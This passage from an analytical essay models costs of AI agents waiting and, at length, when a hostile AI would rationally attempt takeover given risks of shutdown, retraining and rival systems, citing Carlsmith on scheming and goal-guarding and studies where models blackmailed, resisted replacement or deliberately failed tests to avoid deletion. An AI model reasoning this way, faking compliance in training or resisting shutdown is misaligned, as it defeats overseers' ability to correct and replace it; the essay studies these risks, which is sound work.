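Many disputes may be of this kind. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, writes that people leave most of their legal claims unpursued because access to justice is too difficult, and that AI sharply reduces the cost of producing legal documents. *The New Pro Se* (2026) suggests that AI may affect whether people sue at all, particularly those without a lawyer, who find the documents hard to write.

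Court records fit this account. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases in which people represented themselves had long averaged 11%, but rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase was concentrated in case types that rely on formulaic documents and was absent from more complex ones, as we would expect if the work of writing had been the obstacle.

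It is harder to establish how many of these people used AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for their AI-text detector did not include legal writing. This weakens the evidence that AI caused the increase, but not the evidence that an increase occurred. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports on a Stanford study that tried to adapt its detection method to legal documents. The study found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of the civil suits filed this year in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases.

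*Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that win rates have not improved as filings have increased, and that courts were more likely to dismiss complaints that showed signs of AI use. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says people without a lawyer still very rarely win. But win rates don't include private settlements, and a company might well settle a weak claim if fighting it costs more.

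The results are better for consumer complaints, where an AI-written letter may be all a person needs. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed more than 1.1 million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After the release of ChatGPT, financial firms gave some form of relief in 49.3% of complaints probably written with AI and 39.9% of those probably written without it. After allowing for differences between complainants, the study estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. People who would otherwise have been less likely to succeed were also more likely to use AI.

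But these complainants did not necessarily win by holding out longer. In experiments with 1,010 people, Shin and colleagues found that AI editing made relief more likely even when the facts of a complaint stayed the same, because it made the complaint clearer and more professional. AI can therefore help a person get a concession from a large firm through better writing rather than greater patience.

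Making complaints easier to write can also make everyone wait longer. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reports that British public bodies are receiving more and longer complaints, without extra money to deal with them, and that this is adding to backlogs. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* describes professional representatives who used AI to answer a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages, many of which contained errors. A longer queue makes going without an agreement harder for a person who needs the money soon. The firm keeps the money in the meantime, so it may regain some of the power that people gain when complaints are easier to write.

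Large firms can also use agents to negotiate with less effort. Liang and Xu note that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that automation lets it bargain with suppliers whose contracts were once too small to justify the effort. A small supplier that used to keep its terms because nobody at Walmart had time to question them may now have to defend them against an agent.

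## Compute and upkeep while waiting

The factory's agent in the earlier example cost 50 cents an hour, or $360 for a 30-day month. A real agent can cost far less or far more, depending on what it does while it waits. It may exist only as stored files, run occasionally to check for a reply, or run continuously.

### Stored, waking and running

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. If a model has 500 billion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is 500 gigabytes. Lambda, a company that rents out computing power, charged $0.20 per gigabyte per month for storage in 2024, according to its web page *Train & fine-tune models on a GPU cloud built for AI workloads*. At that rate, storing the file costs $100 a month. The model's provider keeps one set of weights for all its customers, so each customer's agent adds only the record of its negotiation,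 which might take up a few megabytes and cost less than a cent a month to store.

Providers charge for each token an agent reads or writes when it wakes to check for replies. A token is a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. Suppose the agent checks once an hour, and each time reads 20,000 tokens of instructions and past messages and writes 500. Over a month it reads 14.4 million tokens and writes 360,000. ModelIndex.ai's *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026) lists one provider's prices for the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as $0.27 per million tokens read and $1.08 per million written. At those prices, a month of hourly checks costs $3.89 for reading and $0.39 for writing, or $4.28 in total. Checking once a day would cost 18 cents a month.

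Waking costs more if the model is private, because its owner has to load it onto rented hardware. According to IntuitionLabs, Amazon's cloud service charged $55.04 an hour in October 2026 for a server with eight Nvidia H100 AI chips, which has enough memory for the 500-gigabyte model. Renting the server for ten minutes a day adds up to five hours a month, or $275, plus $100 for storage.

Keeping that server on all month costs about $39,600, or about $23,000 at Lambda's price of $3.99 per chip per hour. One server can handle many conversations at once, so a customer's agent that runs nonstop on a shared model costs less. If the DeepSeek agent took a step every ten seconds instead of every hour, its bill would be 360 times as high, or about $1,540.

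The most capable models cost much more to run continuously. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two years' production of AI hardware could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If a fifth of that computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Assuming employees work 40 hours a week, and pairing the two low estimates and the two high ones, this implies a price of roughly $13,000 to $32,000 a month for each agent running continuously.

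The human buyer in the factory example cost $600 a day, which comes to $12,600 for a month with 21 working days.

| What waits | How it waits | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Private model | Stored only | $100 |
| Agent on a cheap shared model | Checks once an hour | $4 |
| Private model | Runs ten minutes a day | $375 |
| Agent on a cheap shared model | Takes a step every ten seconds | $1,540 |
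| Agent on a top-tier shared model | Runs nonstop | $13,000–32,000 |
| Private model | Runs nonstop on its own server | $23,000–40,000 |
| Human negotiator | Spends ten minutes a day on the dispute | $263 |
| Human negotiator | Works on it full-time | $12,600 |

People can also wait cheaply. Suppose a negotiator checks the dispute for ten minutes a day and spends the rest of the day on other deals. This costs about 60 times as much as the agent that checks hourly, but less than the private model that runs for ten minutes a day. A system that needs its own server all month costs more than a full-time negotiator. When the parties bear fixed costs per round, a small difference in cost can decide who gets nearly everything at stake, so an agent that has to keep running can lose its advantage.

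### What the hardware could earn elsewhere

The opportunity cost of keeping hardware free for a waiting system is what the hardware would earn in its best other use. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that data centres earned about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity on contracts of three to six months, and $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. At those rates, a company that held one megawatt in reserve would give up between $0.8 million and $3.3 million a month.

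Switching the hardware off would recover very little of this, because the owner has already spent most of the money on the building and the chips. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, the owner could save at most $75,000 a month per megawatt.

A system can wait for $100 a month only if the hardware it would run on is serving someone else. This is a problem for the premise that an AI's strength grows while it waits, because a stored system can't earn trust, make plans or take over part of an electricity grid. It can still benefit from changes in the world, such as people relying more on AI in general, but it can't do anything to bring them about unless it runs, and then someone has to pay for the hardware.

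In Yampolskiy's scenario, the system does useful work while it waits. If customers pay for that work, the system's owner has no reason to switch it off. This is the most plausible way for a system to gain strength while waiting. But the system can pursue its own aims only through the paid work itself or with the computing power that work leaves over, and the arrangement lasts only as long as customers want what it produces.

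A system that gave up its hardware to save money might also have trouble getting it back. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that H100s for immediate rental were sold out from February to April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush to rent chips that raised H100 rental prices by 40%. But shortages can end quickly. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. During a surplus, the opportunity cost of a reserved server falls, and a system that needs to restart can find a server more easily.

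### Other work in the meantime

An agent can often do other work while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that need information from a busy person but can continue with parts of their task that don't depend on it. Suppose an agent has four hours of such work, and the person has a one-in-four chance of being free to answer in any given hour. If the agent finishes its work before asking, the task takes eight hours on average, half of them spent waiting.

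If the agent asks immediately and works in the meantime, the average time in hours is

b + (1 − a)^b/a

where b is the number of hours of other work and a is the chance that the person is free in a given hour. With b at 4 and a at 0.25, this gives about 5.3 hours, so the agent is idle for only 1.3 hours on average instead of four. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier.

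Keeping busy while waiting reduces only the cost of idleness. In the model, each period the task stays unfinished still has a cost, just as the factory with the stopped line still bears a cost for each day it goes without the part.

Human negotiators fill their waiting time with other work too, but a firm can start another copy of a software agent whenever it needs one, so a slow negotiation doesn't hold up the next. The bottleneck then tends to be the people in charge. In the model by Wang and colleagues, all the agents share one person, who answers at most one question per period, so each additional agent that needs an answer can make the others wait longer.

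### What falling prices do

Delay can even save money, because the price of a given level of AI performance is falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI performance, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if $1,000 pays for 100 runs of a task today, it would pay for about 1,300 in a year.

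Whether it makes sense to wait depends on how much the result is worth. Let V be its value, C the cost of computing it today, and d the discount factor for one year. Running the task now yields V − C, while waiting a year yields d·(V − C/13). Running it now is better if

V/C > (1 − d/13)/(1 − d)

For a party that discounts by 5% a year, d is 0.95 and the right-hand side is about 18.5. A job that costs $13,000 today should wait a year unless its result is worth more than about $241,000. If the result would lose half its value in a year, the right-hand side falls to 1.9, and the job should go ahead now if its result is worth more than about $25,000.

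The 13-fold estimate is uncertain, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year, but this hardly changes the calculation. Even at 5-fold, a party that discounts by 5% a year should wait unless the result is worth at least 16 times the cost, because the price still falls by 80% in a year.

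The savings from waiting depend on how recently AI became able to do the job. When AI first reaches a new level of performance, the price of that level falls by 66% a quarter, according to Roodman and Bye, but two years later it falls by only 32% a quarter. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competition drives the price down. A $13,000 job that needs the newest abilities might therefore cost about $4,400 three months later, whereas a $13,000 job that models could already do two years ago might cost about $8,800.

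Someone who hires AI for a task benefits from these price cuts, but a particular system that waits mostly doesn't. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Most of that saving came from using a different model, so anyone who had stored o3 and restarted it would have missed it. Better chips and software can make an old model cheaper to run, but the rent on an H100 rose in early 2026.

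The bicycle buyer can switch to a cheaper agent halfway through the haggling and still aim for a low price. A system with aims of its own can't do this unless the new model shares them. After it had spent a year in storage, its level of performance would be available for about a thirteenth of the old price, and better systems might have taken its place. A system on a fixed budget can't solve this by keeping up with the best models. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running models at the frontier rises roughly 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

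### Who pays the bill

Most AI systems have no income or property, so a company or customer has to pay for their upkeep. A system can wait only as long as that company or customer is willing to keep paying. The bicycle buyer may never notice a charge of $4 a month, but could still cancel the agent after buying a different bicycle. A firm that pays $23,000 a month for a server will probably ask whether it is worth the money.

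AI developers have strong reasons to ask too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that use by the company's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently grown at that rate. At that pace, a monthly bill of $1,000 would exceed $4 million after a year. A system that ran up costs like these while it waited would soon have to compete with other projects for the same chips.

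A system that earned its own upkeep would not depend on one payer's patience. There is little direct evidence on whether an agent could do this. An agent on a cheap shared model would need to earn only a few dollars a month to keep checking for messages, but one running a top-tier model nonstop would need to earn at least $13,000 a month. Epoch AI gave six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Customers may still pay for work that falls short of this standard, but they would probably pay less. Li and Bye also warn that the supply of agents may outgrow demand, which would reduce what each agent could charge.

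Even a profitable system might not stay profitable. Suppose it sells $60,000 worth of work a month and pays $23,000 a month to rent its server. If cheaper models push the price of that work down at the 13-fold yearly rate while the rent stays the same, its income will fall below the rent after about four and a half months. To keep running longer, it would have to improve, find work that newer models can't do, or persuade someone else to pay.

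## Shutdown, replacement and retraining as reasons to hurry

An AI system may lose its server if it can't pay for it, and a newer model may replace it even if it can. Its developers might also keep it running but retrain it so that it no longer pursues the aims it had. Any of these could happen during a long wait, so a system with aims of its own may have a reason to hurry even if it doesn't mind delay in itself.

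### Why a risk of removal works like impatience

Suppose an operator may shut a system down at any time, with a constant hazard rate of h a year. The chance that the system is still running after t years is

e^(−ht)

where e is about 2.718. If the system gets nothing after a shutdown, a payoff t years away is worth only this fraction of what it would be worth to a system that was sure to survive. Discounting at a constant rate r multiplies the payoff by e^(−rt), which has the same form. As with a person's risk of dying, the two effects add up to a total discount rate of r + h.

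A system with a 70% chance of removal each year has a 30% chance of lasting the year, so e^(−h) is 0.3 and h is about 1.2. The system should therefore discount at about 120% a year even if it has no time preference. The rate can exceed 100% because it applies continuously to the remaining value. A payoff one year away keeps 30% of its value, and one three years away keeps less than 3%. At 11.4% a year, the highest rate that Fish and colleagues found in language models' choices, a payoff three years away would keep more than 70%.

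### When waiting stops paying

If nothing improved with time, any risk of removal would be a reason to act at once. But Yampolskiy's argument assumes that an AI grows stronger while it waits. Let p(t) be the chance that the system succeeds if it acts at time t, and suppose that it gets nothing if it fails or if someone removes it first. The value of a plan to act at time t, as a fraction of the value of certain success, is then

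p(t)·e^(−ht)

Over a short interval, the first factor grows at the rate p'/p, where p' is the speed at which the chance of success is rising. The second factor shrinks at the rate h. Waiting therefore pays as long as

p'/p > h

and the best moment to act comes when the two are equal. If the system also has a time preference, h becomes r + h. The size of the prize cancels out, so a larger prize is no reason to wait longer.

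Suppose the system's chance of success doubles every year (a continuous growth rate of 0.69), and let h be the yearly rate at which systems are shut down, replaced or retrained. If h is 0.3, the system has a 74% chance of surviving a year. Waiting a year multiplies the expected value of its plan by 2 × 0.74, or about 1.5, so it should wait. If h is 1.2, the chance of surviving falls to 30%, and waiting a year reduces the plan's expected value by 40%. The system should then act immediately, however poor its chances are.

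The chance of success can't keep doubling past 100%, so it is more realistic to assume that the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double each year. A system that starts with a 5% chance and faces a hazard rate of 0.3 should then wait about 4.6 years, until its chance reaches 57%. It has only a 25% chance of lasting that long, so waiting gives it a 14% chance of success overall, almost three times its chance if it acts at once. At a hazard rate of 1.2, it should again act immediately.

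The hazard rate may also fall as people come to depend on the system, as Yampolskiy expects. Comparing p'/p with the current hazard rate can then be misleading. Suppose the hazard rate is 1.2 in the first year and zero afterwards, and the system's chance of success doubles each year. Waiting one year cuts the plan's value by 40%, but waiting three years raises it to 2.4 times its starting value. A system might therefore accept a dangerous first year to become hard to remove.

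### Retraining and later generations

Goal modification is an outside change to a system's aims, made by retraining or editing. For a system that pursues a particular outcome, it can be as bad as a shutdown, because the modified system will work towards something else. Developers may modify a model's goals on purpose, to make it safer, or by accident, while training it for other tasks. They may also drop a model for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, such as a competitor overtaking it or the board dismissing the chief executive.

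Some writers on AI risk conclude that a hostile AI may not be able to wait long. It would have to weigh how quickly its goal is likely to change against how quickly its chances are improving, which is the earlier comparison with goal modification included in h. Takeover attempts would then come earlier, and from weaker systems, than the idea of a treacherous turn suggests. These writers find this somewhat encouraging, because such a system might still have many of the weaknesses of today's language models, and precautions that would be useless against a far more capable AI might work against it.

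The conclusion assumes that the system judges the trade-off well. A system that is barely capable of a takeover might act too early or wait too long because it reasons badly. Even if any system with a realistic chance of success would be fairly rational, it could be good at planning in general and still reason poorly about its own future aims. A system with bad odds might also prefer not to attempt a takeover, and instead bargain openly for part of what it wants or just do its job.

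The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the same problem in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He describes three hypothetical successive models, GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8. GPT-6 wants to make a certain data structure, but its developers' controls will prevent it from ever escaping, and only GPT-8 will be able to escape. Even if GPT-6 keeps its goal through its own training, this won't help get the data structure made unless GPT-8 has the same goal.

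GPT-6 would have to influence what GPT-7 cares about, and GPT-7 would have to do the same for GPT-8. Carlsmith doubts we can take this for granted, because each model would need the knowledge and the opportunity to do it while its developers continued to monitor and train it. The risk of losing the goal would also compound with each generation. If each new model had a 50% chance of inheriting the goal and a new generation appeared every year, failed inheritance alone would create a yearly hazard rate of 0.69. This would cancel the whole benefit of waiting if the chance of success doubled every year.

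How far ahead a model's goals extend also limits how long it has reason to wait. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months but has no chance of escaping for at least a year, so it has no reason to wait for the escape. Faster AI progress would make this limit less important, since a useful opportunity might then arrive within months.

Carlsmith also considers what a model gives up by waiting. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible might be able to make a dozen now, before its developers notice and modify it, or 10^70 after a successful takeover. Even a tiny chance of the second outcome outweighs the dozen. But a model that mainly wants at least one paperclip to exist can have nearly everything it wants today, so it has little reason to wait. How much a system would gain from takeover can therefore determine whether it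 waits at all, although it doesn't affect the best time to act for a system that has nothing else to gain.

### Whether a change of aims has to be a loss

A model might protect its goal by playing along with training. If it behaves as training rewards, whatever its goal, then the goal no longer affects its score, and training puts no direct pressure on the goal to change. *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, another part of Carlsmith's report, distinguishes two versions of this idea. In the extreme version, the goal stops changing once the model starts to play along. In the looser version, the goal changes much less than it otherwise would.

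If the goal has no effect on the score, training creates no pressure to preserve it either, and might alter it while adjusting something else. Even the extreme version would protect the goal only within one model's training, so it would not help if the developers replaced the model with one trained from scratch.

A second reply is that a similar goal may be good enough. Carlsmith notes that models built and trained in similar ways may end up wanting similar things, without any of them having to arrange it. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a removed system's successors would on average achieve a fraction s of what it could expect from acting now. Removal then costs it only the remaining 1 − s, and waiting pays as long as

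p'/p > h·(1 − s)

If the chance of success doubles every year and the hazard rate is 1.2 per year, the system should wait when s, the resemblance between generations, is above about 0.42. A fairly loose resemblance could therefore remove the pressure to act early.

But small changes can add up to a large one. A system might tolerate slight changes to its goal, planning to act before they went too far. After some of these changes, it would judge further ones by its goal at that point, and they too would look slight. The original goal could disappear without any version of the system having seen a reason to act.

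Some evidence suggests that language models respond differently to being replaced depending on how closely the successor resembles them. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the benchmark scores of two AI systems and asked which one a company should use. Each model answered once as the system already in use and once as its proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. The replacement always had the higher average score, by up to five percentage points.

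The study measured how often a model favoured itself in both roles. This rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. It was highest when the replacement was only slightly better. When the prompt described the replacement as a fine-tuned (further trained) version of the old system, the rate fell from 77% to 68% in one version of Qwen3-30B and from 33% to 17% in another. The second drop is less certain because that version's results varied widely between runs.

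In a test with real model names and scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether such preferences come from deliberate tuning or from what the models learned about product families. Rarely resisting replacement doesn't prove good judgment, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores.

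The prospect of replacement gives an AI system a reason to hurry only if the system cares about outcomes after its own removal and expects its successors to neglect them. A system that aims only to do its current job well loses nothing if the next model has different aims.

### How long models stay in service

Published retirement schedules give a rough idea of the hazard rate for today's models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when the company withdraws each model from general use, and OpenAI publishes a similar list. Many of both companies' model names include a date close to the model's release, so its time in service is easy to estimate.

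| Model | Date in name | End of general access | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
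| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |

Twelve Claude models have both a date in their name and a fixed retirement date. They last 12 to 25 months, with an average of 15.6. If the hazard rate h is constant, the average lifetime is 1/h, so h is about 0.77 a year, which means a 54% chance of removal each year. The five OpenAI models in the table last almost 21 months on average, which gives a rate of about 0.58 a year.

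This limits what Yampolskiy's argument can prove from its first premise, that AI doesn't age. At a rate of 0.77 a year, a particular model has about a one in five million chance of remaining in service for 20 years. Many generations of models would have to carry out a plan that takes decades, so its success would depend on whether they shared its aim.

The actual risk rises after a model's first year, though. None of the twelve Claude models was retired in its first year, and Anthropic gives its current models an earliest retirement date, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is November 9, 2027. After the first year, the twelve lasted another 3.6 months on average, a hazard rate of about 3.3 a year. A system whose chance of success doubled yearly would gain by waiting during its first year but lose by waiting longer.

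Developers also announce retirements in advance, which gives part of the risk a known date. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI gives at least six months for its generally available models, but sometimes only two weeks for previews, and it reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons. A system that its developers caught pursuing hostile aims could therefore expect much less time than these notice periods suggest.

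The schedules measure a commercial risk that applies only to access through the companies' own services. They don't cover retraining, and they don't apply to models whose weights anyone can download, since a developer can't withdraw copies that other people already have.

### What stored weights are worth

A model can be retired without being deleted. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that, in tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid replacement. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, but it has not promised to act on them.

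Storing a model costs far less than keeping it available, and Anthropic says the cost of offering old models rises roughly in proportion to the number offered. It has so far made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, though it hopes to make past ones available again eventually. OpenAI's retirement page contains no commitment to preserve weights, but some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

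For a system with aims in the world, the value of preservation depends on whether anyone will restart it in time. Suppose the chance of a restart is k a year, the system discounts at r, and a restart would put it back in as good a position as before. Storage then preserves a fraction

k/(k + r)

of the value the system had when it stopped. With both rates at 5% a year, the fraction is one half. If the system wants something done by the end of the month, the fraction is practically zero. If it doesn't discount at all, storage preserves nearly everything, provided that the company survives and eventually restarts it.

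Even a modest chance of a restart can change the best time to act. Suppose a system has a discount rate of 5%, a hazard rate of 0.77 and a chance of success that doubles every year. Without preservation, its total discount rate is 0.82, which exceeds the growth rate of 0.69, so it should act at once. If storage preserves half the value, the effective hazard rate falls to 0.385 and the total to about 0.44, so it should wait. A credible promise of preservation may therefore make a desperate early move less attractive, but it also reduces what a system loses by waiting for a better opportunity.

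Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights might not hold for a truly dangerous AI, the most important case here. *On model weight preservation* argues that if a company had to shut down such an AI, keeping the weights could be reckless, because someone might steal them or the AI might get them out. It says Anthropic should then break its promise. The promise would do little to reassure a hostile system that foresaw this.

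Some systems might value their own continuation rather than any result in the world. Whether a stored file of weights counts as continuation is a philosophical question, and *Model weight preservation* finds the direct case for preserving weights weaker than it first seems, although it welcomes the precedent. In the discussion of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a reader suggested restarting old models from time to time, which would better satisfy a wish for self-preservation. Another reader objected that this would have most of the costs of running them full-time. The first replied that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so one run a month would need very little computing power.

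In its retirement interview, Claude Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with its retirement and hoped that its "spark" would survive in later models. Taken at face value, this answer suggests that the model cares more about its successors than about its own operation. But Anthropic warns that such answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company.

### Whether a threat of replacement changes behaviour

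The most direct evidence comes from simulations in which a model reads that it is about to be replaced. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), 16 models from several developers each played an email agent at a fictional company. The agent read that an executive planned to replace it later that day, and it had information it could use to blackmail him. The experimenters wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to stop the replacement, and they ran each model 100 times in each condition.

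In one condition, the model had an assigned goal and its replacement would pursue the opposite one. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described the replacement as a better performer with exactly the same priorities. In a control condition with neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. The table gives the rates for six of the models.

| Model | Replacement with opposite goals | Replacement with the same goals |
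|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

The threat of replacement alone changed the behaviour of most models. GPT-4.1 behaved like a system that resists losing its goal but not being replaced. Claude Opus 4 resisted almost as often when its successor would carry on in the same way, though some models wrote in their reasoning that the successor's priorities might not really be the same. The difference between the columns is hard to interpret because the second condition removed both the assigned goal and the difference between the old and new systems.

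The wording of the instructions may explain part of the result. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation depended on a single line about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Some models may also have treated the scenario as a story. When the experimenters asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the cases where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

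Anthropic has since changed its training. *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to the time of that report resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. But a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The system card for Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, reports many clear signs that the model recognised the test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real situation of this kind.

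Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, tested 15 newer models in 142 less extreme simulated situations. In each, a person left the agent to make a decision that affected the agent itself, such as accepting a shutdown or handing its work to a replacement. They counted any behaviour that prevented, delayed or reversed the change the person needed, including repeated objections. Such behaviour occurred in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, ranging from 4% with Gemini 4 Argon to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

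In the 12 situations that Zhang and colleagues varied systematically, agents facing permanent deletion resisted, and the necessary step did not happen, in 24% of episodes. The rate fell to 12% when agents faced only a restricted mode that kept their configuration and data. This gives some support to the safety case for preserving models, although an agent in restricted mode is still running and a stored one is not. The milder threat reduced the rate by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but hardly changed it for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

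In another comparison, agents took a short knowledge test. They deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

Agents often resisted for reasons other than their own survival. When a person asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Across all episodes where agents resisted, they gave their own fate as the reason in 37%, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, they resisted citing their own fate in 3% of all episodes, down from 10%, and citing the task in 12%, the same as before.

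These experiments show that a threat of removal can make some models resist, but the threat was always immediate. No model could wait months for a better chance, so the results don't show whether a model would weigh a growing chance of success against the risk of losing its position.

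## Competition from rival and successor systems

An AI system can lose ground by waiting even if nobody shuts it down or retrains it, because developers keep releasing better systems. It may become more powerful relative to people every year and still fall behind other AI systems. If those systems have different aims, one of them may take whatever the first was waiting for.

### Dividing by the number of rivals

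Some writers on AI risk use a simple model of this dilemma. Let P be the chance that a system would prevail over people if it acted now, and let N be the number of AI systems competing for the same prize, including the system itself. If the competitors then fight it out on equal terms, the system's overall chance of success is

P/N

Waiting is worthwhile as long as P grows at a faster rate than N, much as it was in the earlier calculation while the chance of success grew faster than the hazard rate.

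The table follows two systems that each start with a 1% chance against people and no rivals. The first system's P doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while N grows by 50% a year. For the second system, the two growth rates are swapped.

| Years waited | First system: P | N | Overall chance | Second system: P | N | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1% |
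| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 4 | 0.56% |
| 4 | 16% | 5.1 | 3.2% | 5.1% | 16 | 0.32% |
| 6 | 64% | 11.4 | 5.6% | 11.4% | 64 | 0.18% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% | 25.6% | 256 | 0.10% |

The first system should wait about 6.6 years, until it is certain to prevail over people. Its overall chance of success is then 6.8%, and waiting longer would only give more rivals time to emerge. A faster plan could serve it better even if that plan were less likely to work against people. If the chance of prevailing over people quadrupled every year but could never exceed 50%, the best time to act would be after 2.8 years, with an overall chance of 16%.

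The second system loses a quarter of its overall chance every year, so its chance is highest today and it should act at once. This is true whether P begins at 10% or at 0.001%.

The systems that improve most slowly therefore have the most reason to hurry, but they are also unlikely to succeed. Like the risk of retraining, rivalry could lead to early, failed attempts, which would give people a chance to tighten security. However, a weak system might prefer to bargain or just do its job.

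A system might also gain time if rivals arrived more slowly. Suppose that, for the second system, new restrictions on AI cut the growth of N from 100% to 20% a year, but that bringing them about halves P. If the restrictions begin in year 3, the system's overall chance eventually reaches 2%, twice its chance if it acted immediately. If they begin in year 6, the chance never returns to 1%. Even with the year-3 start, the gain takes 13 years, and at the rate Anthropic has retired its models, almost none would still be in service by then.

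That risk of removal also matters for the first system. Its P grows at a continuous rate of 0.69 a year and its N at 0.41, a difference of 0.29. Waiting is a mistake if the hazard rate is higher than that difference, and the average lifetime of Claude models implied a rate of 0.77. However, a successor that takes over the system's work shouldn't be counted as both a removal and a rival.

### How quickly newer models arrive

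Nobody can measure N directly, because it depends on how many systems have aims of their own, and there may be none today. But release dates show how soon a newer model overtakes a leading one. According to Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 in less than nine months, an average of 65 days apart. Anthropic released four successors to Claude Opus 4 in eleven months, an average of 82 days apart.

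The pace has hardly changed since. Figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) imply that Claude Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Claude Fable 5. By December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken both. Claude models with fixed retirement dates last 15.6 months on average, so at one release every 82 days, five successors in a model's own line would come out before it retired.

Competitors catch up quickly too, including developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Raschka found that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the average gap since January 2026 was four months.

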